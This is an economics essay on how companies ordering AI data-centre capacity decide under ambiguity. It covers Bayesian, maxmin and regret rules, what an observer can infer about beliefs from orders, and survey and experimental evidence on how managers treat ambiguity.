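A risk-neutral Bayesian company buys the site if it thinks the chance of fast demand is above 12.5%, and buys the chips as well only if it thinks the chance is above 50%. Companies that put the chance at 15%, 30% or 45% therefore all buy only the site. The site is cheap compared with what it makes possible, and the company can still avoid nearly two thirds of the cost if demand disappoints.

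The decision rules also agree on buying the site if the company again considers any chance from 20% to 70% reasonable. Under the maxmin rule, buying the site is worth 0.04, buying nothing is worth −0.28 and buying everything is worth −0.20. The largest regret is 0.4 for buying the site, 0.6 for buying everything and 1.8 for buying nothing. Even Bewley's company, which leaves the status quo only when a change is better under every prior, would buy the site, because doing so is better than doing nothing at every probability in the range. It would not go on to buy the chips, because that is better under some of its priors but not others.

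This agreement depends partly on what the site would sell for if demand is slow, when other owners may be selling too. If the site would then be worthless, a Bayesian company would buy only the site, without chips, only if its probability lay between 20% and about 38%. Below 20% it would buy nothing, and above about 38% it would do better to buy the chips too and open early.

Dividing the work into smaller stages brings back some of the differences between the rules. Suppose the company could buy only land and a place in the queue for power, for 0.05, which it loses if demand is slow. If demand is fast, it can still build, but it opens later and gains only 0.6. A Bayesian company would take this step if it thought the chance of fast demand was more than about 5%. The maxmin company now buys only the land and the place in the queue, because they are worth 0.08 to it and the finished site only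 0.04. A Bayesian company with a probability of 45% still buys the whole site, and so does a company that minimises its largest regret. All of these companies start, but ambiguity aversion affects how far they go before they know more.

Companies sometimes commit to chips before the building is ready, because AI memory is scarce and they may find no chips available if they wait. Reserving supply early brings forward part of the largest cost, unless the contract lets the company cancel or resell its share. The value of staging therefore depends on the contracts as well as the order of construction.

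A company with an empty site also has to decide when to give up on it. Miao and Wang's analysis of firms leaving an industry suggests that ambiguity about future demand makes the company sell sooner, because it values the site by its worst prospects. But ambiguity about the resale price makes it hold on longer, because selling now looks worse. After a disappointing year for AI, both kinds of ambiguity would probably increase, so the company might either sell early or keep an idle building for years.

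## What an order reveals about beliefs

An observer who sees a company's order wants to infer the belief behind it. In the capacity example, each extra unit of $100 billion gains 1 if demand is fast and loses 1 if it is slow. Suppose the observer knows every payoff and is unsure only about the company's decision rule.

### The capacity example in reverse

Suppose the company orders 2. It then loses 0.5 whether demand is fast or slow, so a little extra money is worth the same to it in both cases. Ordering slightly more would gain in one case exactly what it lost in the other, so a Bayesian company would change its order unless it thought the two cases equally likely. An observer who assumes the company is a risk-averse Bayesian therefore infers that it gives each case a probability of exactly 50%, without needing to know how risk-averse it is.

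If the company is risk-neutral and uses the maxmin rule, the same order shows only that its set of priors includes 50%. Ranges of 5% to 55% and 45% to 95% both lead to an order of 2. A risk-neutral Bayesian would order 1 at the midpoint of the first range (30%) and 5 at the midpoint of the second (70%).

For any other order, the observer has to know how much the company dislikes risk. Suppose its utility is −e^(−a × profit), the exponential form, where a larger coefficient a means more risk aversion. The probability p of fast demand then follows from the order q:

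log(p/(1 − p)) = 2a(q − 2)

A company with a coefficient of 1 strongly dislikes risk. It would pay about $43 billion to avoid a fair coin toss to win or lose $100 billion.

| Order | Risk-neutral Bayesian | Bayesian with a = 1 | Risk-neutral maxmin company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 50% | at most 12% | top of the range is at most 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | range includes 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% | bottom of the range is 50% |
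| 5 | at least 50% | at least 99.8% | bottom of the range is at least 50% |

A company that minimises its largest regret without using probabilities orders 3. The observer who assumes a coefficient of 1 will infer that the company believes fast demand is 88% likely. The inferred probability would be 73% with a coefficient of 0.5 and 55% with 0.1. The observer could not tell from the order that the company had used no probability. The other version of the regret rule, which uses the range from 20% to 70%, gives an order of 2.6. From that order, the observer with a coefficient of 1 would infer a probability of 77%, which is higher than any the company considers possible.

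An observer can learn more about a maxmin company from the largest and smallest orders, though only about one end of its range of probabilities. If it orders 5, even its most pessimistic prior must give fast demand a probability of at least 50%. An observer who mistook the company for a risk-neutral Bayesian would conclude that its single probability was at least 50%, and would probably underestimate its confidence. If it orders 1, its most optimistic prior must give fast demand a probability of at most 50%. These limits depend on the payoffs. If the company lost 2 in position for each missing unit, an order of 5 would show only that its lowest probability was at least 29%.

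### The probabilities that support a choice

The table is a special case of a more general result about choice under ambiguity. Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki (2008), in *Subjective Beliefs and Ex Ante Trade*, study a definition of belief that still works when a person has no single probability. A probability distribution p supports an option f if

E_p[g] ≥ E_p[f] for every option g that the person likes at least as much as f

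with payoffs measured in money. In words, anything the person would accept in exchange for f looks at least as valuable as f when judged by p. If she likes mixtures of options at least as much as the options themselves, and can choose any order between two limits, then her chosen order has the highest expected profit under at least one distribution that supports it. An observer who knows the payoffs can work out which distributions would make the order best in this sense. The choice reveals that at least one of them supports it.

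A Bayesian's supporting probability may be quite different from her belief. For each state, it is proportional to the probability she believes multiplied by the value to her of an extra dollar in that state. Take the company with an 88% belief in fast demand and a coefficient of 1, which orders 3. It would lose 1.5 if demand were slow, so an extra dollar is worth much more to it in that state. This offsets the low probability of slow demand and makes the supporting probability 50%. A Bayesian's supporting probability equals her belief only when she is risk-neutral or the option pays the same in every state.

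For a risk-neutral maxmin company, the supporting probabilities are the ones in its set that give the chosen order its lowest expected profit. At an order of 3, slow demand is the worse case, so only the lowest probability in the range supports the order. The rest of the range doesn't affect the choice, so the observer cannot recover it. At an order of 2, every probability in the set gives the same expected profit, so the whole set supports the order. But because the company was choosing among orders that trade a possible gain of 1 against a possible loss of 1, its choice shows only that 50% is somewhere in the set. To find the ends of the range, the observer would have to see what the company chose when the possible gains and losses were different.

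Rigotti and colleagues use supporting probabilities to work out when people should trade. If the group's total wealth does not depend on the outcome, giving everyone a sure payoff is efficient if and only if they share at least one supporting probability. Suppose the two maxmin companies above both started with sure payoffs and considered betting against each other on fast demand. Their ranges overlap between 45% and 55%, so there is no bet that both would prefer to not betting. Two risk-neutral Bayesians with probabilities of 30% and 70% could easily agree on one. An observer who saw that the maxmin companies did not bet might wrongly conclude that they held the same view of AI demand.

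### Beliefs that move while the order stays put

Economists first noticed this loss of information in financial markets. *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio* (Dow and Werlang, 1992) studies an investor who divides her wealth between a safe asset and an uncertain one. It describes her beliefs with non-additive probabilities, which can add up to less than one for an event and its opposite. She might assign 0.2 to fast demand and 0.3 to slow demand, leaving 0.5 unassigned because her information is poor. In a simple case like this, her choices match those of a maxmin investor who thinks the chance of fast demand lies between 20% and 70%.

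Suppose she is risk-neutral and an asset pays $1 if demand is fast and nothing if it is slow. She buys it if the price is below 20 cents, because it is a bargain even on her most pessimistic prior. If the price is above 70 cents, she sells it short, promising to pay the $1 herself if demand is fast. Between those prices she does nothing. Dow and Werlang contrast this range with standard expected utility, which predicts exactly one price at which an investor neither buys nor sells short. For a Bayesian who puts the chance of fast demand at 45%, that price is 45 cents.

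The gap appears because the maxmin rule has a kink at the safe position. If she holds a little of the asset, she worries about slow demand and uses a 20% probability of fast demand. If she owes a little of it, she worries about fast demand and uses 70%. Because her worst-case probability jumps when her position crosses zero, a small change in the price gives her no reason to buy or sell.

For a company afraid of losing position, the kink is at an order of 2, where profit is the same in both cases. Ordering 2 is equivalent to the investor staying out of the market.

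If better news about AI moves a maxmin company's range from 20–70% to 40–90%, the company still orders 2. A Bayesian with a coefficient of 1 whose probability rose by the same amount, from 45% to 65%, would raise its order from 1.90 to 2.31. An observer therefore can't conclude from a company's unchanged plans that a major AI release left its expectations unchanged.

The price per unit can also change without changing the maxmin order. A higher price reduces profit equally in both cases at any given order, so the two profits are still equal at an order of 2. With a range from 20% to 70%, the company keeps ordering 2 even if the price rises by up to 40% or falls by up to 60%. The Bayesian with a coefficient of 1 and a probability of 50% would cut its order from 2 to 1.90 if the price rose by 10%.

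Because the example has only two levels of demand, it exaggerates how little the order can change. With many levels, no order would give the same profit at all of them, and there would be a kink wherever two priors tied for worst. Where they tie depends on the priors, so changes in belief could move the order somewhat, though small price changes still would not.

At the edge of the flat stretch, a small change in beliefs can change the order a lot. When the bottom of a risk-neutral maxmin company's range rises from 49% to 51%, its order jumps from 2 to 5. A maxmin company with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 would raise its order gradually as the bottom of its range rose above 50%, and would not order 3 until the bottom reached 88%.

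### Distrust of a model looks like dislike of risk

The multiplier rule has no kink, so a company that uses it responds to small changes in prices and beliefs just as a risk-averse Bayesian would. In the capacity example, its order matched that of a Bayesian with exponential utility and a coefficient of 1/θ. A few lines of algebra show why. Let x(s) be the profit in state s and q the reference model. With linear utility, the rule values an order at

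min over all p of { E_p[x] + θ × R(p‖q) }

where R is again relative entropy.

1. Define a distribution p* that shifts weight towards the low-profit states: p*(s) = q(s) × e^(−x(s)/θ)/Z, where Z is the sum of q(s) × e^(−x(s)/θ) over all states.
2. Substituting p* into the expression in braces turns it into θ × R(p‖p*) − θ × log Z.
3. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. The imaginary opponent therefore chooses p*, and the order's value is −θ × log Z.

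The value rises whenever Z falls, and −Z is the expected value of −e^(−x/θ) under the reference model, which is what the exponential Bayesian maximises. Both companies therefore rank all orders the same way.

With a reference probability of 45% and θ = 1, for example, both order 1.90. An observer who saw only that order could not infer the 45%, because a Bayesian with a probability of 27% and a coefficient of 5 would order the same amount. With orders at other prices, the observer could work out the probability and the coefficient separately, but could not tell whether the coefficient measured dislike of risk or distrust of the model. Strzalecki shows that a rule based on the distance between models coincides with this form of expected utility only if it measures that distance by relative entropy.

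The two companies value bets with known odds differently. A fair coin toss that pays $100 billion or nothing is worth $50 billion to the multiplier company, because it has linear utility and trusts the coin's odds. The same toss is worth about $38 billion to the exponential Bayesian. If the prize depended instead on an uncertain event to which both assigned a reference probability of 50%, both would value the bet at about $38 billion.

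Companies do face some known odds, for example when they insure buildings against fire, but the stakes are usually too small to help an observer. With a coefficient of 1, the Bayesian would pay only about $5 million to avoid a fair coin toss for $1 billion. An observer would struggle to distinguish such a small premium from what companies pay for insurance for other reasons.

### A published inference from AI spending

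Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, apply the backward method to real spending plans. They start from the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. For 2026 they use a forecast of $755 billion, based mostly on company guidance. For 2027 they use their own estimate of $1,090 billion, because no company had given formal guidance for that year.

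Their method asks how much more productive AI capital must have become to justify this spending. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to productivity. They assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced what wore out, so the companies began with a stock of 155/0.25 = $620 billion. An unexpected productivity boom then multiplied the stock they wanted by a factor B. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, the companies had to close the gap and also replace worn-out equipment, so

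total spending = 620 × (0.25 + B − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × B)

If total spending is the four-year sum of $2,452 billion, B is about 2.7. By this reasoning, the companies invested as if AI-sector productivity had risen to 2.7 times its earlier level, and any smaller boom would have made the investments unprofitable.

In the second step, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and an independent 50% chance of one in 2030. They call the outcome "moderate" if there are no further booms, "transformative" if there is one and "singularity" if there are two. The table gives their estimates for AI's share of the economy and its cumulative addition to GDP around 2030. The last three columns show how likely each outcome is if the annual chance of a boom is 20%, 50% or 70%.

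| Further booms | AI share of output | Addition to GDP | Likelihood at 20% | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 5.4% | 64% | 25% | 9% |
| One | 19.0% | 19.7% | 32% | 50% | 42% |
| Two | 38.7% | 58.2% | 4% | 25% | 49% |

The growth estimates within each row do not depend on the 50%. Neither does the factor of 2.7, because the model assumes that companies did not foresee the rise in the chance of a boom until 2028. The long-run results depend on a different probability, about 4% a year after 2030, which Wachter and Wachter derive from stock-market valuations. They infer dividend growth of about 7% a year from share prices and attribute all of it to further booms. The 4% therefore reflects the expectations of investors, which needn't match those of the managers who place the orders.

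The likelihoods of the three outcomes, however, depend entirely on the assumed 50% annual chance of a boom. Weighting each outcome's addition to GDP by its likelihood gives an average of about 26%. If the annual chance were 20%, the average would be 12%, and if it were 70%, the average would be 37%. A company that cannot choose among those probabilities has no single growth forecast, and the chance of two further booms could be as low as 4% or as high as 49%.

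Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it gives the greatest uncertainty about whether a boom will happen in a given year. It does give the largest variance, but it is still one definite probability. A company that holds it treats the next two years as two tosses of a fair coin, so the likelihoods of zero, one and two booms are 25%, 50% and 25%. If the company instead gives equal weight to 20% and 70%, and thinks the same unknown chance applies in both years, they become 36.5%, 37% and 26.5%. Even for a Bayesian, doubt about the chance makes zero or two booms more likely relative to exactly one.

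The 50% chance also determines what the companies should spend in 2028. In the version of the model where capital adjusts at once, they spend $1,715 billion that year. With a chance of 20%, they would spend about $906 billion, which is less than the estimate for 2027, and with 70% they would spend about $2,300 billion. Booms never hurt a company in this model because it has no rivals to lose customers to, so a maxmin company that considered every chance from 20% to 70% possible would spend $906 billion. An observer who used the model to work backwards from that spending would infer a chance of 20% and couldn't tell that the company also considered 70% possible.

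#### How firm the factor of 2.7 is

The estimate of 2.7 depends on the assumption that nobody was investing ahead of further booms between 2024 and 2027. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that such anticipation would make the true boom "somewhat" smaller, but the effect could be large. Their spending data determine only how much the companies' desired capital grew, which reflects both the boom that has happened and the value of being ready for the next one. The table uses their spending figures and their 4% chance after 2030 but assumes that companies could expect another boom of the same size during those four years.

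| Annual chance companies already expected | Size of the boom | Addition to GDP, no further booms | Addition to GDP, two further booms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 5% | 58% |
| 20% | 2.2 | 4% | 31% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3% | 18% |
| 70% | 1.8 | 2% | 14% |

The rows with high probabilities are extreme because they require companies to have expected a boom every year while none came. But even a 20% chance almost halves the growth in the "singularity" outcome. The same spending is consistent with a large boom if companies thought another was unlikely, or a smaller boom if they thought another was likely.

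Fear of rivals would have a similar effect. Suppose that, since 2022, companies' need to protect their positions has raised the benefit of an extra unit of capital by a quarter. The boom needed to explain the spending then falls from 2.7 to 1.9. If that fear had raised the benefit by about 93%, it could explain all of the growth in capital without any rise in productivity. That is hard to believe when AWS sales are growing at almost 40% a year, but a smaller effect is quite plausible. Wachter and Wachter discuss the related problem that companies in a winner-take-all race may each invest in the hope of capturing the whole market. When they apply their formula to each company separately, as though it would be the only survivor, the implied boom ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

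The calculation is also sensitive to ordinary accounting choices. About 44% of the spending in it is the estimate for 2027. If spending that year only matched the 2026 forecast, the factor would be about 2.4. Wachter and Wachter get 2.2 when they use a depreciation rate of 15%, which allows for long-lived buildings. They also treat every dollar spent as a dollar of real capital, so a rise in chip prices counts as higher productivity.

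None of these changes removes the increase in spending or makes it look routine. Wachter and Wachter also say that their method measures the boom managers believe has happened, which may turn out to be an illusion. They mention reasons their figure could be too low, such as timid managers or companies that hold back investment to protect a monopoly. Ambiguity about the size of the boom could also make it too low. A maxmin company with no fear of rivals would invest according to the smallest boom it considered possible, and 2.7 would then be the bottom of its range.

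### When AI becomes capable and when customers pay

The booms in Wachter and Wachter are increases in what AI capital produces, so the dates of these booms are closer to revenue dates, when customers pay, than to the capability dates that most AI forecasts give. To infer a capability date from an order, an observer has to know how long the company expects customers to take to adopt and pay for the new systems.

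Suppose the company thinks AI systems will reach some important level of ability in one to three years, and that large-scale revenue will follow one to five years later. Revenue could then arrive two to eight years from now. If the company's chips take two years to arrive and last for six, that range covers their entire working life. The order would look like a very good decision if revenue came at the start of that range, but if it came at the end, the company would be about to scrap the chips.

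Even an observer who knew the exact expected revenue date might learn nothing about the capability date. Revenue in five years fits capability in one year with a four-year lag, or capability in three years with a two-year lag. Any revenue date between four and six years away is consistent with every capability date in the company's range, so only earlier or later dates are informative. At the extremes, revenue in two years requires capability in one, and revenue in eight years requires capability in three.

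The same problem arises with probabilities. Let C stand for a capability breakthrough in the next few years and F for fast demand. Then

P(F) = P(C) × P(F if C) + P(not C) × P(F if not C)

The order depends only on P(F), the probability of fast demand. One company might put the chance of a breakthrough at 90% and the chance that fast demand would follow at 60%. Another might reverse the two figures. If neither expects fast demand without a breakthrough, both put P(F) at 54%, and as risk-neutral Bayesians both order 5. A third company might give a breakthrough only a 10% chance. It might think fast demand is 90% likely if the breakthrough happens, and still 55% likely if it doesn't because existing AI products are selling well. Its P(F) is about 59%, so it also orders 5, although it considers a breakthrough much less likely than the other two do.

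Ambiguity weakens the link further. Suppose a maxmin company thinks the chance of a breakthrough is between 40% and 90%, and the chance of fast demand after one is between 50% and 80%, with no fast demand otherwise. Multiplying the two lowest figures and then the two highest gives a range for fast demand of 20% to 72%, so the company orders 2. Then its researchers report a result that convinces it the chance of a breakthrough is 90%. The range for fast demand narrows to between 45% and 72%, which still includes 50%, so the company still orders 2 even though it is now almost certain that powerful AI is near.

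A small order can be just as misleading, because a company may have time to wait if revenue lags behind capability. If it can build a data centre in two years and is sure that customers will take at least three years to adopt a new kind of AI, it can order after the breakthrough. A company with the same build time that expects customers within a year of the breakthrough has to order before it happens. Two companies that expect the breakthrough on the same date could therefore place very different orders today because one expects its customers to adopt the technology later.

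## Evidence on how firms, managers and investors treat ambiguity

An observer has to know how a company handles ambiguity to interpret its orders correctly. The evidence comes from surveys of managers, experiments and company accounts, and almost all of it concerns businesses other than AI.

### Whether managers think in single probabilities

Most business surveys ask managers for one probability, so the answers cannot show whether managers have a single probability in mind. For *Uncertainty is More Than Risk* (2020), Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues asked German manufacturers at the start of each quarter, from spring 2013 to the end of 2017, how likely sales were to rise in that quarter. Managers could give one percentage, give a lower and an upper percentage, or tick "don't know". The sample contains 4,646 quarterly answers from 569 firms. Most respondents were senior managers, and the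 median firm had 100 employees.

| Answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Certain (0% or 100%) | 18% |
| A single probability in between | 59% |
| An interval | 23% |

Intervals therefore make up 28% of the answers from managers who were uncertain. Among the 422 firms that answered at least five times, 76% gave an interval at least once. This share is less striking than it sounds, because each firm had at least five chances to give one. If every firm had an independent 28% chance of giving an interval in each answer, about 81% would do so within five answers. Managers mostly switched back and forth. Those who gave an interval and were still uncertain the next quarter gave another one 45% of the time.

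The draft's introduction gives the average interval width as 20 percentage points, but the average lower and upper ends, 30% and 47%, are only 17 points apart. In a follow-up survey in 2018, nearly two thirds of firms said they would choose an interval when they expected unusual sales, and about half when their business environment had changed a lot. About 40% mentioned caution. Roughly four fifths of firms based their answers on regular quantitative planning, whether or not they used intervals, so firms don't seem to use intervals because their managers are bad with numbers.

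Neither single probabilities nor intervals predicted well whether sales would rise. Sales rose roughly 44% of the time when managers gave a 10% chance of an increase, and roughly 72% of the time when they gave a 90% chance. The midpoints of the intervals were about as inaccurate as the single probabilities. When the midpoint was low, sales rose more often than even the top of the typical interval implied. A maxmin company with intervals like these would guard against the wrong range of probabilities.

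A manager who answers with an interval perceives ambiguity but is not necessarily averse to it, and might still average the two ends and place orders as a Bayesian would. In the survey, managers whose answers had the same midpoint made similar sales forecasts whether they gave an interval or a single number. This suggests that those who gave intervals did not build their worst case into their forecasts. They may still have built it into their decisions, which the survey question did not cover.

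In the newest version, a set of conference slides from June 2022, Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2022) use 16 quarters of data and again find that 76% of firms gave an interval at least once. At the same conference, the economist Andreas Fuster (2022) read the results differently in *Discussion of “Uncertainty is More Than Risk”*. He pointed out that most managers are happy to give one number, that single numbers and intervals are similarly miscalibrated, and that switching between them looks fairly random. On that reading, surveys lose little by asking for a single probability. He suggested checking whether interval answers predict what firms do or plan to do, after controlling for the midpoint. That seems the right test, because an interval that never affects a decision would be little help in interpreting an order.

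Fuster also suspected that intervals were fairly rare because managers think about next quarter's sales all the time. He cited a study by Pamela Giustinelli, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari in which about half of people over 50 without dementia preferred to give a range for their chance of developing it. Estimating demand for AI capacity several years ahead is probably closer to estimating the chance of dementia, so the German figures may understate how often people ordering that capacity lack a single probability for future demand.

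### Experiments on attitudes

In *Hopes and Fears* (1999), Kip Viscusi and Harrell Chesson asked 266 business owners and managers about storm damage linked to climate change. When the chance of a loss was small, respondents were ambiguity-averse, preferring known odds to vague ones. When it was large, they were ambiguity-seeking, apparently because vague odds left room for hope. The switch came at a probability of around 50%.

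Two large experiments suggest that founders are no less averse to ambiguity than other people. Håkan Holm, Sonja Opper and Victor Nee compared 700 chief executives from the Yangzi delta in China with 200 other people in *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (2013). The executives were no more willing to accept risk or ambiguity, but they were more willing to accept uncertainty that came from competing with others or trusting them. Martin Koudstaal, Randolph Sloof and Mirjam van Praag studied 2,288 entrepreneurs, managers and employees in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (2016). The entrepreneurs described themselves as less risk-averse, but when real money was at stake, they were less averse only to losses, not to risk or ambiguity.

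A founder who enjoys racing other AI companies may therefore still dislike not knowing the odds that demand will arrive, so inferring one attitude from the other would be a mistake.

Companies usually make large decisions in groups, and group discussion seems to weaken ambiguity aversion. In *Group Decisions Under Ambiguity* (2014), Steffen Keck, Enrico Diecidue and David Budescu found that groups made ambiguity-neutral choices more often than individuals did. But executives also have to justify their choices to others, which may have the opposite effect. Stefan Trautmann, Ferdinand Vieider and Peter Wakker tested this in *Causes of Ambiguity Aversion* (2008) with bets in which the prize was one of two films on DVD. Ambiguity aversion disappeared when the experimenter did not know which film a participant preferred, so that nobody else could tell whether the participant had won.

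A board both discusses an order and judges the executives who proposed it, so these experiments don't settle which effect is stronger. The stakes were also tiny, since participants risked only going home with the wrong film. An executive who loses a billion dollars on a bet with unknown odds has far more to justify.

### Unlikely gains and long-shot bets

The standard urn experiments use chances of winning near one third or one half. In *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal* (2018), Martin Kocher, Amrei Lahno and Stefan Trautmann varied the odds in experiments with more than 500 participants. They found the usual aversion to ambiguity when gains were moderately likely, but people were neutral towards ambiguity or sought it when gains were unlikely or losses were possible.

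One explanation is that people find it hard to tell vague probabilities apart and treat them all as closer to fifty-fifty. Stephen Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker found this tendency, which they call ambiguity-generated insensitivity, in a representative sample of the Dutch public (*Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, 2016). It makes a vague 5% chance of a gain look better than it is and a vague 90% chance look worse.

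Suppose a company moves every vague probability a fifth of the way towards 50%. It then acts as though the chance of fast demand were

0.8p + 0.1

where p is its best estimate. A 5% chance counts as 14%. The table applies this invented rule to the capacity and staging examples from earlier sections.

| Decision | Bayesian threshold | Threshold with insensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a data-centre site instead of nothing | 12.5% | 3.1% |
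| Order 5 units, when each missing unit costs 2 in lost position | 29% | 23% |
| Buy the chips as well as the site | 50% | 50% |
| Order 5 units, with no loss of position | 67% | 71% |

Insensitivity most affects cheap bets with a small chance of a big gain. A company might buy land, or a stake in a young AI laboratory, when it thinks the chance of fast demand is only 4%. An observer who assumed the company was Bayesian would conclude that it put the chance above 12.5%. Insensitivity has much less effect on the largest orders, which are worth placing only if fast demand is fairly likely, and can even reduce them.

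The managers' fear of unlikely losses pushes in the same direction. If a company thinks early demand is unlikely but would be very damaging, vague odds could make it buy more protection. Maxmin can produce this effect but not the earlier one, because a maxmin company never prefers vague odds to known ones with the same midpoint. Schröder's rule can produce both because it puts some weight on the best case.

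Most of these results come from experiments with small prizes, in which participants could not lose much. They are more relevant to a large company's small investments than to a commitment that could bankrupt it.

### Investment, cash and research spending

Company accounts show real decisions with large stakes, but researchers who use them have to measure ambiguity from outside. *The Impact of Ambiguity on Managerial Investment and Cash Holdings* (Neamtiu, Shroff and colleagues, 2014) uses two measures for the whole economy. One is how much professional forecasters disagree about corporate profits. The other is the variance premium, which is roughly the extra amount investors pay for protection against swings in share prices, beyond the swings they can expect. When either measure is high, companies tend to invest less and hold more cash. The paper also finds that ambiguity lowers the value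 of investment opportunities while risk raises it, which matches the two-year example of waiting to build.

Both measures have weaknesses. Forecasters can disagree even if each has a definite probability in mind, and the variance premium also rises when investors become more averse to ordinary risk. Bad economic news could raise either measure and also reduce investment directly. Neamtiu and colleagues report that their results hold after they control for risk, investor sentiment and economic conditions, but this is hard to establish because the measures move for every company at once.

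Cash holdings are a doubtful sign of ambiguity aversion. Lee and Rivera (2019) model a manager who is neutral towards risk but averse to ambiguity about future cash flows. When long-term cash flow becomes more uncertain, the manager pays money out to shareholders at a lower level of cash, whereas more risk would make the manager hold on to cash for longer. The manager's worst-case beliefs also give extra weight to recent cash flows, so to an outsider this caution would look like naive extrapolation from the latest results.

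Coiculescu, Izhakian and Ravid (2023), in *Innovation Under Ambiguity and Risk*, measure ambiguity separately for each company. They treat research as buying the right to make a product later. In their example, a drug costs $100 to produce and is worth either $120 or $80, so the company produces it only in the good case. With even odds, the right to produce is worth $10. An ambiguity-averse company values it at $9.80 if the chance of the good case might be 40% or 60%, and at $9.20 if the chance might be 30% or 70%. Ambiguity should therefore reduce research spending, while risk should increase it because risk raises the value of such a right, as it did for the right to build a plant.

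Their measure comes from share prices, and Coiculescu, Izhakian and Ravid (2023), in *Internet Appendix for Innovation under Ambiguity and Risk*, give the details. In outline it works like this:

1. For each trading day, estimate from five-minute share returns how likely returns of different sizes were, after removing the effect of the company's debt.
2. See how much each of these probabilities varied from day to day within a month.
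3. Average the variances, giving more weight to the more likely returns.

If a return of a certain size had a 50% probability every day, it would add no ambiguity. If the probability were 40% on half the days and 60% on the rest, its variance would be 0.01. The median company in the sample scores 0.0143.

The main sample has 66,733 quarterly observations of 2,746 American companies that did some research between 1993 and 2016. Coiculescu and colleagues compare each company with itself over time and control for its sales, debt, cash flow, risk and other characteristics. The table shows what their estimates imply if a company's ambiguity doubles from the sample median.

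| Companies | Change in research spending over the next year |
|---|---|
| All | −0.13% of assets |
| High-tech | −0.27% of assets |
| Other | −0.06% of assets |

The median company spends 5.1% of its assets on research each year, so the change for the whole sample is under 3% of a typical research budget. The effect is probably not due to chance, but it is small. Higher risk is associated with more research spending, as the theory predicts, but also with fewer patents.

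More seriously, the measure may not capture ambiguity at all. The distribution of returns can change from day to day for reasons investors understand, such as an earnings announcement. Even if investors face ambiguity about the next five minutes of trading, a manager planning ten years of research may face something quite different. Surprisingly, high-tech companies score lower on the measure than others. Coiculescu and colleagues suggest this is because high-tech companies mostly expand in businesses they already know, while others have to look for growth in unfamiliar markets.

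They also point to survey evidence that managers' uncertainty about growth rises with the volatility of their company's shares. That supports share prices as a guide to risk more than to ambiguity. Better support for the measure comes from Izhakian and David Yermack's finding that executives exercise their stock options earlier when measured ambiguity is high and later when risk is high. This suggests that the measure picks up something executives react to differently from risk.

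Most AI capacity orders are capital spending, not research. Coiculescu and colleagues expected ambiguity to matter less for capital spending, but their example was refurbishing an office building. Building a data centre for customers who may not exist yet is more like developing a new drug, their example of research.

Companies facing ambiguity may also shift their spending instead of cutting it. Herron and Izhakian find in *Real Investment Under Ambiguity* that companies with high ambiguity invest less in their own growth and bid for other companies more often, especially those with low ambiguity. They also find that the bidder's ambiguity falls after the deal. Someone who looked only at internal investment could therefore mistake a shift toward acquisitions for a loss of confidence.

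None of these studies isolates companies that fear losing position. Most of the theory behind them assumes that a company loses nothing by staying out. *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* argues that, under this assumption, ambiguity generally deters investment more than an equivalent risk does. Beauchene (2019), in *Is ambiguity aversion bad for innovation?*, models two companies racing for a patent and reaches the opposite conclusion. If the winner takes business from the loser and the companies are unsure how the product market will turn out, greater ambiguity aversion makes them more likely to invest in research, whereas greater risk aversion makes them less likely to. Ambiguity aversion had a similar effect in the capacity example, where the maxmin order rose above the Bayesian one when the company had a position to lose. An average across thousands of companies could hide both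 reactions, so the small negative effect in the research data may be a poor guide to AI companies.

### Waiting in the COVID-19 crisis

Ambiguity usually changes slowly, but in March 2020 uncertainty of every kind jumped within days. In *Subjective Uncertainty, Expectations, and Firm Behavior*, Lautenbacher (2021) used this jump to test whether uncertain firms postpone investment. He studied 654 German firms whose managers had rated their uncertainty and expectations on scales from 0 to 100, in February and again between 16 and 24 March. In April, about 43% of the managers who had answered in the March window said they had postponed investment because of the crisis.

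After controlling for firms' expectations, Lautenbacher found that the firms whose uncertainty rose most were no more likely than others to postpone investment. Falling expectations mattered much more. A ten-point drop was associated with a chance of postponement about five points higher. Rising uncertainty did not affect job cuts either, although a firm waiting for more information should delay layoffs as well as investment.

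Waiting should have been attractive, since about 80% of managers in a later survey rated their equipment hard to resell. The result therefore counts against the simplest version of the option to wait, although firms that were already more uncertain in February did postpone more often. It doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity, because a manager who reports an uncertainty of 80 out of 100 could mean either a wide range of outcomes with known odds or no idea of the odds. The news may also have been so bad that many firms would have stopped investing even if they had known exactly how the crisis would unfold.

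Uncertainty does seem to affect firms' plans in calmer times. In *Uncertainty and Change* (2021, revised October 2025), Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues asked German manufacturers for their best and worst cases for sales growth in the coming quarter. The two cases were 12.4 percentage points apart on average. When a firm's gap widened, it planned lower employment and prices. The gap still mixes risk with ambiguity, but measuring it doesn't require managers to rate how uncertain they feel.

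The gap also widened after good news. A firm's gap for the next quarter was about two points wider after a quarter in which it grew ten points more slowly than usual, and about one point wider after one in which it grew ten points faster. Bachmann and colleagues explain this with a model in which managers trust unfamiliar signals less. By the same logic, a cloud company that has just had its fastest growth in years could be more optimistic about AI demand and less sure of its forecast. However, the firms in the survey are mostly small, established manufacturers, and the median firm in the wider survey is 45 years old.

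### Whose attitude a company expresses

Even if every executive had a measurable attitude to ambiguity, a company's orders would depend on who decides and how. Suppose five directors each assign a single probability to fast demand: 20%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 70%. Each would vote to order 5 units if their probability were above 50%, and 1 unit otherwise.

- If the majority decides, the company orders 1, like a Bayesian with a probability of 45%.
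- If any change of plan needs every director's agreement, the company keeps whatever plan it already has, which is Bewley's rule of inertia.
- If the director at 70% is a founder who controls the company, it orders 5.

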